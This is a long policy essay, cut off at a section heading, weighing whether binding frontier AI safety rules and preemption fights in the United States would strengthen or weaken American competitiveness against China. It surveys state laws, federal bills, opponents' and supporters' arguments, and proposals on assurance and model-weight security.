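# Would AI Safety Rules Make the United States More Competitive, and Would International Cooperation Help?

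## What the dispute is about: oversight, competitiveness and the rules now in force

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 the leading ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they can write software, do research and work through long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help an attacker break into computer systems, and perhaps help someone build a biological weapon. Governments have argued since about 2023 over whether to put binding rules on the companies that build these models. In the United States, much of that argument is about China. If Congress required the largest developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities, publish the results and report serious accidents, would American companies do better or worse against Chinese ones?

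Opponents of an AI safety law say it would make the United States less competitive, because testing and paperwork take time that Chinese developers would use to catch up. Supporters say it would make the country more competitive, because hospitals, banks and foreign governments prefer technology they have some reason to trust.

The public debate is often about much heavier measures than this. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that critics of Democrats who want to pause advanced AI say a pause would stunt innovation and weaken the country against China. They may be right, but their argument may not apply to a duty to publish test results, which is a very different law. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat and co-founder of a new House caucus on AI safety, complains that Washington too often treats the options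 as doing nothing or banning AI altogether.

### Safety rules and three kinds of competitiveness

"Safety rules" here means binding duties on developers of frontier models, such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting, security and audits. "Oversight" means those rules plus their enforcement. Neither term includes voluntary promises, which are most of what exists at the federal level. The government body that tests AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which in mid-2026 was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It checks some models before public release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 kept the arrangement voluntary.

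Model-level rules apply to the handful of very rich companies that build frontier models. Application-level rules apply to the businesses, schools and hospitals that use AI, so their costs fall on many ordinary organizations. The best-known American example of application-level rules is Colorado's AI Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 and later postponed. As passed, it applied when an AI system helped decide who got a job, a loan or a place to live. The employer or lender had to assess the system for discrimination and tell people about its use. The act also put duties on companies that build such systems, but coverage depended on how a system was used, so a Denver lender running a small, old model could be covered while a frontier developer with no customers in those fields was not.

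Competitiveness is the harder term to define. It can mean the capability of a country's models, their share of world markets, or how widely the country's own economy uses AI. A single rule can improve one of these and worsen another. If a law made developers wait six weeks for an outside auditor's report before releasing a model, the best American model on sale would be six weeks older than it would otherwise have been. A six-month lead over China would shrink by nearly a quarter. But if the report also persuaded a hesitant hospital chain to start using the model, domestic use of AI would rise. Someone who says the law hurt competitiveness and someone who says it helped could both be right, and they would keep disagreeing until one of them said which measure they meant.

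### Where the United States and China stand

The United States is ahead of China in AI capability. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) put China's best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier and said the American lead held across mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks. The United States was also ahead in December.

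Much of the gap comes from compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Spending gives a rough idea of the difference. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, widen the gap but have also pushed China to make its own chips. Domestic products took nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's and sees the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity as China's main near-term bottleneck.

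Chinese developers have stayed close anyway. Chan attributes this to more efficient model designs, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets a follower copy some of a leader's abilities cheaply, though Chan does not think it fully explains China's progress.

China leads in openness. Many of its developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, while most of the top American models are available only through a paid service. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. American companies still earn far more from their models, so which country leads in world markets depends on whether the measure is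 revenue or number of users.

This shift toward Chinese open models happened while no federal statute imposed safety rules on American frontier developers. Chan attributes it to the Chinese models performing well and costing little or nothing. The absence of federal safety rules was therefore not enough to prevent the shift, though this doesn't show that such rules would be harmless.

### What the states require

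There is no federal law, so the binding rules come from three states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, followed by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315.

California and New York apply their full set of duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts two such companies, xAI and OpenAI. It relies on a list by the research group Epoch AI that had only three models above the compute threshold in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). The count is almost certainly too low, because developers seldom publish their training compute, and it is hard to believe that the current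 flagship models from Anthropic and Google used less than GPT-4.5, which dates from early 2025. Still, no Chinese model was on the list. A compute threshold will tend to cover more companies in the country that has more compute, which gives opponents of these laws a fair point.

A covered company must write a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe, and must publish it, with redactions if needed. The laws count as catastrophic an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They are concerned with models that help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or other serious crimes with little human involvement, or slip out of their developer's control. The differences are in the details:

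| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | September 2025 | December 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional; company must disclose whether it used one | Optional; company must disclose whether it used one | Mandatory |
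| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company under California's full duties, the maximum is about a fifth of one percent of a year's revenue, so a single fine is unlikely to frighten anybody. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. (CSIS gives the later date for California too, apparently in error.)

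These laws are less ambitious than earlier proposals. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act, along with a ban on deploying models that pose too much risk. California added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, leaving Illinois as the only one of the three states to keep the requirement.

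CSIS set six state bills, including the failed and pending ones, beside the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, a set of company pledges made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures recur across all nine:

- writing a safety framework and keeping it up to date
- publishing it
- assessing a model's dangerous capabilities
- taking steps to reduce the risks

The rules differ, however, on whom and what they cover. The EU, for example, applies its heaviest duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation.

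According to CSIS, the texts agree so much on method because many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups worked on all of them at about the same time, and because the leading developers already do much of what the texts set out. This should trouble both sides of the dispute. A law that mostly writes down existing practice can't cost the leaders very much, but a cautious buyer also learns little from it, except that a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework. Existing practice is also unimpressive. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the best company's risk management a score of 34%.

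### The federal bills and the fight over preemption

Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Developers want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety and slow the spread of American AI abroad. OpenAI has an obvious interest in preemption, but Lehane is not arguing against safety rules as such, since he also wants federal law to require independent audits and incident reports.

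The Trump administration has tried to clear away state AI laws without putting much in their place. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on these laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration finds onerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested each of these moves. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the group's argument that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws. The group seems to be right about a president acting alone. Its claim about agencies is weaker, since they can sometimes override state law where Congress has given them the authority.

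Political pressure can still work where legal power is insufficient. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill. The White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the main effort in Congress. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". DLA Piper, a law firm, concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI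 Act* (2026) that the language could override all three state frontier laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it, preferring narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

In July the sponsors narrowed the earlier draft by introducing its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers over catastrophic risk. It targets the California, New York and Illinois laws but leaves states free to legislate on privacy, child safety and the use of AI. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier draft.

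In exchange for one rulebook, developers would face a good deal more oversight than any state imposes, judging by the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published framework and a yearly independent audit. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

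The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and developers could challenge either in court. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on those grounds. Companies may value that limit because in June 2026 the government used export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

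The definition of a developer covers any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce", which on its face includes Chinese companies that sell to Americans. It is less clear whether the US government could enforce a yearly audit on companies based in China.

Other members of Congress want different laws. A bill from Senator Blackburn's office relies more on lawsuits. It would make both AI developers and the businesses that deploy AI liable for harm, and would require foreign developers to register an agent. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

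The November elections changed the odds for all of these. In a note to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale counts 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the new House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races open, and expects AI to top the agenda in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The July bill lapses with the old Congress in January, so the sponsors will have to start again.

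They will also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light rules. The vote count supports this. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so by WilmerHale's count a united Democratic Party would still need about thirty House Republicans and a dozen Republican senators. A bill with Republican sponsors and some preemption might win those votes or avoid a veto, but a pause almost certainly would do neither.

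## The case that safety rules would cost the United States its lead

The Trump administration is the most powerful opponent of new AI rules. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He also argued that winning would help with the risks, ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. His tone had softened by November, when he told CBS that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the country a distant second to China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Later that month he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures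 that stifled AI development, IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the fullest official statement of the reasoning. It describes AI as a race for global dominance and calls the technology "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The argument draws on the history of the internet. Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, credits decades of light regulation for the $3 trillion that Americans invested in the internet between 1995 and 2025. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026), he warns that a "bureaucratic AI 'safety' mindset" could put trillions more at risk. Light regulation probably helped, but the United States also had deep capital markets and the world's best research universities, and it is hard to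 say how much each contributed.

Opponents make five main arguments. They depend on different premises and apply to different kinds of rules, so it is possible to accept one and reject the rest.

### Delay compounds

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises the president, gave a short version of this argument in June 2026. Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). His estimate of the lead is close to Chan's from April.

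A month's delay is a serious loss because developers use today's models to build the next ones. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and a law requires a six-week government review of each. If the engineers can use the finished model to start on its successor during the review, every release is six weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If they have to stop work, each generation adds another six weeks to the delay. After four generations the company has lost about five and a half months, which is nearly the whole American lead by Sacks's lower figure.

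The argument is therefore strongest against model-level rules that halt training or internal use, such as the pause Senator Sanders wants. It also has some force against what Sacks calls an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve each model before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Sales help pay for the next round of training, so a late release can slow later models too. The argument has much less force against the three state frontier laws, which don't make anyone wait for approval.

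The case also depends on China not slowing down in return. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, called the hope that China would copy American restraint "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" (White, 2026, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*). Sacks drew the same lesson in July from Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Swanson concluded that China had "nearly caught up". That overstates the result, because the tests covered only front-end coding, but K3 did show that the US lead was small.

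Swanson makes a better point, which is that cheap Chinese open models may have come close to matching Fable's hacking abilities a month after the White House blocked it as a cyber risk. If that is right, blocking an American model provides perhaps a month of safety. Software companies can use that month to fix flaws, but a rule that provides so little protection is worthwhile only if it imposes a small burden.

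### Compliance favors large companies

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule is for the public or the company (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025, transcript).

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens a startup with twenty employees far more than Google, which can easily hire twenty more lawyers. If rules keep startups out, the leaders face less competition and the country tries fewer approaches to AI. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, warns of "freezing competition in place". Vance pointed to Europe's privacy law, which led some small firms to block European users.

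This argument holds only if the rules apply to startups, and a patchwork of state laws reaches them most easily. "You have fifty different states running in fifty different directions," Sacks complained in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). Fortune (2026) quotes him worrying about "1,200 different AI laws in the states". Such figures can mislead, since most bills never pass and only three states have frontier laws. But even a dozen laws like Colorado's, each with its own definitions and paperwork, could cause real trouble for a small company selling hiring software in every state.

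Frontier rules mostly spare small startups. MeriTalk reports that Sacks named California's SB 53 alongside Colorado's law when he complained of a state "regulatory frenzy" that hurts startups. SB 53 is a poor example, because small companies are exempt from its full duties. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold means it could cover a well-funded challenger, but it is very unlikely to cover a tiny startup.

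The argument is harder to answer for open-weight models. Swanson suspects Anthropic and its allies of seeking rules that would lock in one or two leaders and block open developers, including the American companies Nvidia and Thinking Machines. Some safety rules would have this effect whatever the motives behind them. A company can quickly shut off access to a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047 is therefore much harder for open developers to meet, and they are the American companies best placed to compete with China's free models.

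Vance's test of motives applies to deregulation too. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led months of lobbying for the December 2025 order against state AI laws. Large companies evidently see advantages in both regulation and deregulation, so it is better to judge a rule by its effect on competition than by who asked for it.

### Rules grow after they pass

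Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, bases this argument on China's recent experience. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public chatbots in 2023. According to Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), registration was meant to be a light requirement after release, but regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics, which turned the registry into a licensing system.

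Loesel thinks the same could happen in Washington, because an official can ask for almost anything if a developer can't earn money until that official approves. The first condition might be safeguards against cyberweapons, but a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

This argument assumes that officials can block a model, so it applies to rules that require approval of each model before release. A requirement to publish a safety framework gives officials far less to bargain with. The Chinese example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Communist Party controlled what companies could publish long before the registry existed. So far, American legislators have weakened or postponed AI rules more often than they have extended them.

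Recent events in Washington support Loesel better. Swanson objects that the White House "bypassed its own executive order" on voluntary testing when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. But the White House did this without a new safety statute, so refusing to pass one does not protect against officials who want more power. Someone who shares Loesel's fear might reasonably prefer a law with tight limits, such as the FRONTIER Act's rule that suspension orders lapse unless renewed.

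### Officials can't keep up with the technology

Legislators take months or years to write a law, while developers replace their models several times a year. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, warns that companies forced to keep rebuilding their compliance systems will stop making long-term plans. Sacks makes a similar argument against legislating in a panic, and has asked Congress to make sure that whatever it does "actually makes sense".

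Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, adds that existing law already covers many harms. Civil rights law applies to a biased hiring algorithm, and credit reporting law to a biased lending system. If that is right, new rules would add paperwork but little protection. This is a decent argument against rules for how AI is used, but a weak one against rules for the models themselves, because none of these statutes requires anyone to find out before a new model's public release whether it can help build a weapon.

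The commentary also shows how hard it is to predict AI progress. It argued that progress was showing signs of slowing and that systems would probably remain narrow tools for jobs like playing chess and recommending products. Within two years, models were working through long software and research tasks on their own. A statute based on that forecast would soon have been outdated. But Brookings used the forecast to argue against legislating, and a decision to wait can just as easily rest on a bad prediction.

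Model-level rules that fix technical details in statute are the most likely to become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may cover far too many companies as computing gets cheaper, or miss dangerous models that need less computing. Rules that let developers write and update their own safety frameworks are less likely to become outdated, but they leave more to the developers' judgment.

### The largest ecosystem sets the standards

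The White House wrote in the Action Plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." Under the plan's third part, American companies would sell allies a complete package of chips, models, applications and standards. Once a country's banks and ministries had built on American systems, switching would be expensive, and American technical practice would become the local norm. If the United States failed to meet the demand, those countries would buy from China. Vance compared AI to security cameras and 5G equipment, markets where subsidized Chinese products spread quickly because they were cheap.

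It follows that scale should come first, and that rules that raise prices or slow adoption are dangerous even if they don't affect what models can do. This is mostly an argument against application-level rules and the patchwork of state laws, because they fall on businesses that would otherwise be adopting AI. The administration is wary of international rules for the same reason. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that it planned to press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies.

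The argument's weak point is its assumption that safety rules make the ecosystem smaller. The White House blames slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly on complex regulation and partly on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The plan leaves those standards to government agencies working with industry, but if hospitals aren't buying AI because the standards are missing, some rules could enlarge the market. It is also unclear whether "largest" refers to revenue or users. The difference matters because developers who build on a free Chinese model may adopt its conventions without paying anyone.

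### One federal rulebook, or no new rules

Few opponents reject every AI law. The sharper disagreement among them is over whether Congress should write new rules for frontier developers.

Swanson's Heritage commentary comes closest to opposing any safety rules. It says robust competition is often the best regulation and proposes no federal standard, though it calls for action on problems facing children, families and workers. Loesel wants the government to keep testing models through CAISI under voluntary agreements, which need no new legislation. The Brookings commentary opposes a rush to legislate but allows for narrow laws, such as those against sexual deepfakes.

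Sacks, by contrast, wants a federal law. In March, he predicted that Congress could pass a bipartisan framework within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). It would replace many state rules, although Sacks would leave states free to protect children and regulate local AI infrastructure, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy site. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer also favored a national framework and likened a patchwork of state rules to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants lawmakers to target harmful uses rather than how companies build models, an approach that would benefit startups it invests in.

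It is still undecided how light the federal standard should be. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to save the proposed moratorium on state AI rules with compromise wording, but the Senate removed the moratorium anyway, Construction Dive reports. By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. White reports that the draft could require companies to get government approval before launching certain models. That would be very close to the FDA for AI that Sacks warned about.

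### Restrictions that opponents accept

Most people in this camp accept heavy restrictions when the target is China. Vance promised in Paris to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. The White House's Action Plan calls for stronger export controls, suggests checking the location of advanced chips, and threatens tariffs against allies that sell China what the United States won't sell it. Days before Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders, the government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

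These controls cost American companies sales, and they are hard to reconcile with the argument from scale. American Global Strategies takes that argument further than the administration does, saying that export controls on general-purpose AI "may already have outlived their usefulness" and that the country with the largest ecosystem will need a significant presence in the Chinese market. The administration's position is still coherent if the goal is to stay ahead of China rather than to sell as much as possible. A control that costs Nvidia some revenue but delays Chinese developers by a year would then be worth having.

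The plan goes beyond China in one case. It would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". So the White House does accept binding safety checks where it considers the danger serious enough.

It has asked for less on dangerous AI models. The plan has CAISI test frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks in partnership with developers, partly because American models show what adversaries will soon have. Sacks accepts that Anthropic's Mythos is "at the level of a cyber weapon" and says the government should act where there is evidence of a problem. Loesel suggests that companies share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release to give officials time to prepare. But under a voluntary arrangement, the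 government could not make a company take part or stop it from releasing a model despite an alarming result.

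## The case that safety rules would strengthen US market leadership

Supporters of safety rules put more weight on customers than on the race to build the best model. They expect binding checks to win American companies business at home and abroad, because a hospital won't buy an AI system it doesn't trust, however well it performs. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States should lead by offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI. The idea also has support on the right. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Autumn Dorsey (2025) warns that "scale without trust fails to scale at all". The Heritage Foundation published that piece as well as Swanson's attack on the "safety mindset".

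### What deregulation would have to achieve

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country gains more security by getting AI a month sooner than it could by reducing risks through oversight. Abiri coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this belief and argues that if each country drops its safeguards for fear that the other will, both become less safe and neither gets far ahead.

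The sacrifice makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, if rules would have slowed developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri doubts all three conditions. On a public ranking where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity at the time.

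This shows that rivals quickly copy any single advance. It doesn't show that the lead is worthless, because American companies have kept making new advances and were several months ahead in 2026. Someone like Sacks would say that because the lead needs constant renewal, delay can destroy it.

Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules is mixed. The article presents one survey as evidence about AI, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. In it, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. Abiri also concedes that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and affected small banks most. The article's more modest conclusion, that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does, is easier to defend.

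But even if Abiri is right about everything, it follows only that safety rules would do little harm to US competitiveness. To show that the rules would help, supporters need to explain why buyers would pay more for AI that someone has checked.

### The market for lemons

The standard reason comes from economist George Akerlof, who explained in 1970 why good used cars are hard to sell. Buyers can't tell them from bad ones, or "lemons", so they offer an average price that owners of good cars won't accept.

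Suppose half the AI models on sale are reliable and half are not. A reliable model is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $80 to supply, while an unreliable one is worth $40 and costs $20. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70, the average of $100 and $40. Sellers of reliable models would lose at least $10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then realize that only unreliable models remain and offer no more than $40. Nobody sells a reliable model, although each sale would have created $20 of value.

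A credible certificate that costs less than $20 brings the reliable sellers back, because they can charge close to $100, pay for the certificate and still cover their costs.

A high fee won't keep bad models from getting the certificate. An unreliable seller with a certificate can raise its price from $40 to $100, so it would pay up to $60 for one, three times as much as a reliable seller could afford. Only a test that bad models fail will keep them out. If they all pass, buyers go back to offering $70 and the reliable sellers leave again. But the test can make some mistakes, and with a $5 certificate, the market still works if up to a third of the unreliable models pass.

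The market may also not need certificates. If more than two-thirds of models were reliable, buyers would offer more than $80 and good sellers would stay. Buyers can also learn more about an AI model than about a used car, because they can try it for a few dollars, ask other customers and read independent benchmarks. They can switch if it disappoints them, and a confident seller can offer to pay for any damage it causes. Where this private assurance works, an official certificate only adds cost. Akerlof's argument is most convincing for faults that a trial won't reveal, such as a security hole or a failure that happens once in a hundred thousand uses.

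Even then, the argument doesn't show that certificates should be mandatory. Reliable sellers would buy them voluntarily because they could then charge more, so the government might only need to set a standard and punish fraud. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) suggests adding a tax credit of perhaps 10% for customers who choose certified AI services, which would also give foreign developers a reason to meet American standards. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel) proposes a tax credit for safety research as well. Subsidies are easier to pass than mandates, but they leave developers free to ignore the standard and compete on price.

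### More trust and more use at home

The simplest argument is that if the law makes developers test their models, cautious organizations will start to trust the models, more people will use AI, and the economy will gain. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, compares AI to food and air travel, which people buy because they expect that the food won't poison them and the plane won't crash. Wilson, then at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concludes that "there is no tradeoff" between safety and American primacy.

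Dorsey thinks trust matters more in the United States than in China, because the Chinese government can order people to use AI and the US government can't. But this overstates the difference. Dorsey also cites a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, so most of them would probably use AI without being ordered to.

The main problem is that frontier rules address different risks from the ones that make buyers nervous. The state frontier laws deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A hospital wants to know whether the model will misread a scan, and a developer could comply fully with California's SB 53 while selling a model that often does. Dorsey's own examples, chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for children, also fall mostly outside these laws.

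Rules for frontier AI mainly protect people who never bought the model, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for that protection. The market therefore won't provide it, which is a good reason to have the rules. But the argument that safety rules build trust at home is stronger for standards covering particular uses, such as medicine or lending, than for the frontier bills in Congress.

It is also unclear how much distrust holds adoption back. The share of American businesses using AI was 5% in Wilson's article and about 10% in Dorsey's a year later, even though there was no federal safety law. In the Brookings commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) say that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI, but they offer no evidence that it would.

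### Assurance that foreign buyers accept

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank, has the most developed plan for turning safety into exports. It relies on assurance, meaning evidence from someone other than the seller that a model meets a stated standard. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen writes that most organizations that buy frontier AI know less about how it behaves than about their office furniture supply chains.

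Nguyen wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set common tests and certification criteria. Accounting firms would audit AI systems as thoroughly as they audit financial statements. Congress would spend $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation for defense, health and critical services. Large customers would refuse to buy from vendors that couldn't produce the evidence, and insurers would charge more to cover unchecked systems.

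The plan also includes a national system for reporting AI incidents, modeled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Reporting would be voluntary, and an independent board in the Commerce Department would run the system separately from any agency that punishes companies. Congress would have to shield those who report from liability. The system might reveal more than the mandatory reports required by state laws, because a company that fears a fine has good reason to decide that an incident wasn't serious enough to report.

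If foreign banks, hospitals and governments accept American assurance, Nguyen expects the world market to split. Chinese models would win where price matters most, and independently checked models would earn higher prices where failure would do serious harm. Chinese state certificates help companies sell in China, but a European procurement officer can't justify a purchase with a certificate that nobody in Europe recognizes. In that split market, the United States would lead in revenue, though perhaps not in number of users.

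The plan depends on foreigners trusting American certificates more than Chinese ones, and that trust is the part most likely to fail. Nguyen admits that independent evaluators get much of their money from the laboratories they test and a small group of donors. European regulators may prefer their own tests anyway. And since Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a bank in Frankfurt has also had to worry about losing access, a risk that safety audits don't measure.

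The plan is hard for either side to use as evidence because very little of it is binding. Nguyen argues that assurance creates a competitive advantage, but opponents of regulation could accept nearly all of the plan.

### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the finished product without paying to train it. The theft harms the country's lead as well as the developer. Because the developer bears only part of the loss, it will probably spend less on security than the national interest requires. A legal duty to protect weights could correct that and make the American lead last longer.

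The two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both want a security rule. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, says developers should have to protect their model weights and regularly hire people to try to break in. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for protections against insiders as well as hackers. Such a rule should appeal to China hawks who dislike every other safety rule, because it works whether or not customers care about safety.

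However, rivals can also catch up without stealing weights. Arbel and Tokson point out that knowledge spreads through published papers, hired researchers and distillation. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models so they could train their own models on the outputs.

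Sometimes a release alone reveals enough for competitors to copy an approach. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, when it released it in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Requiring companies to secure their model weights would probably still be worthwhile, because stealing the weights saves a rival even more work than copying the idea.

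### Fewer accidents and less backlash

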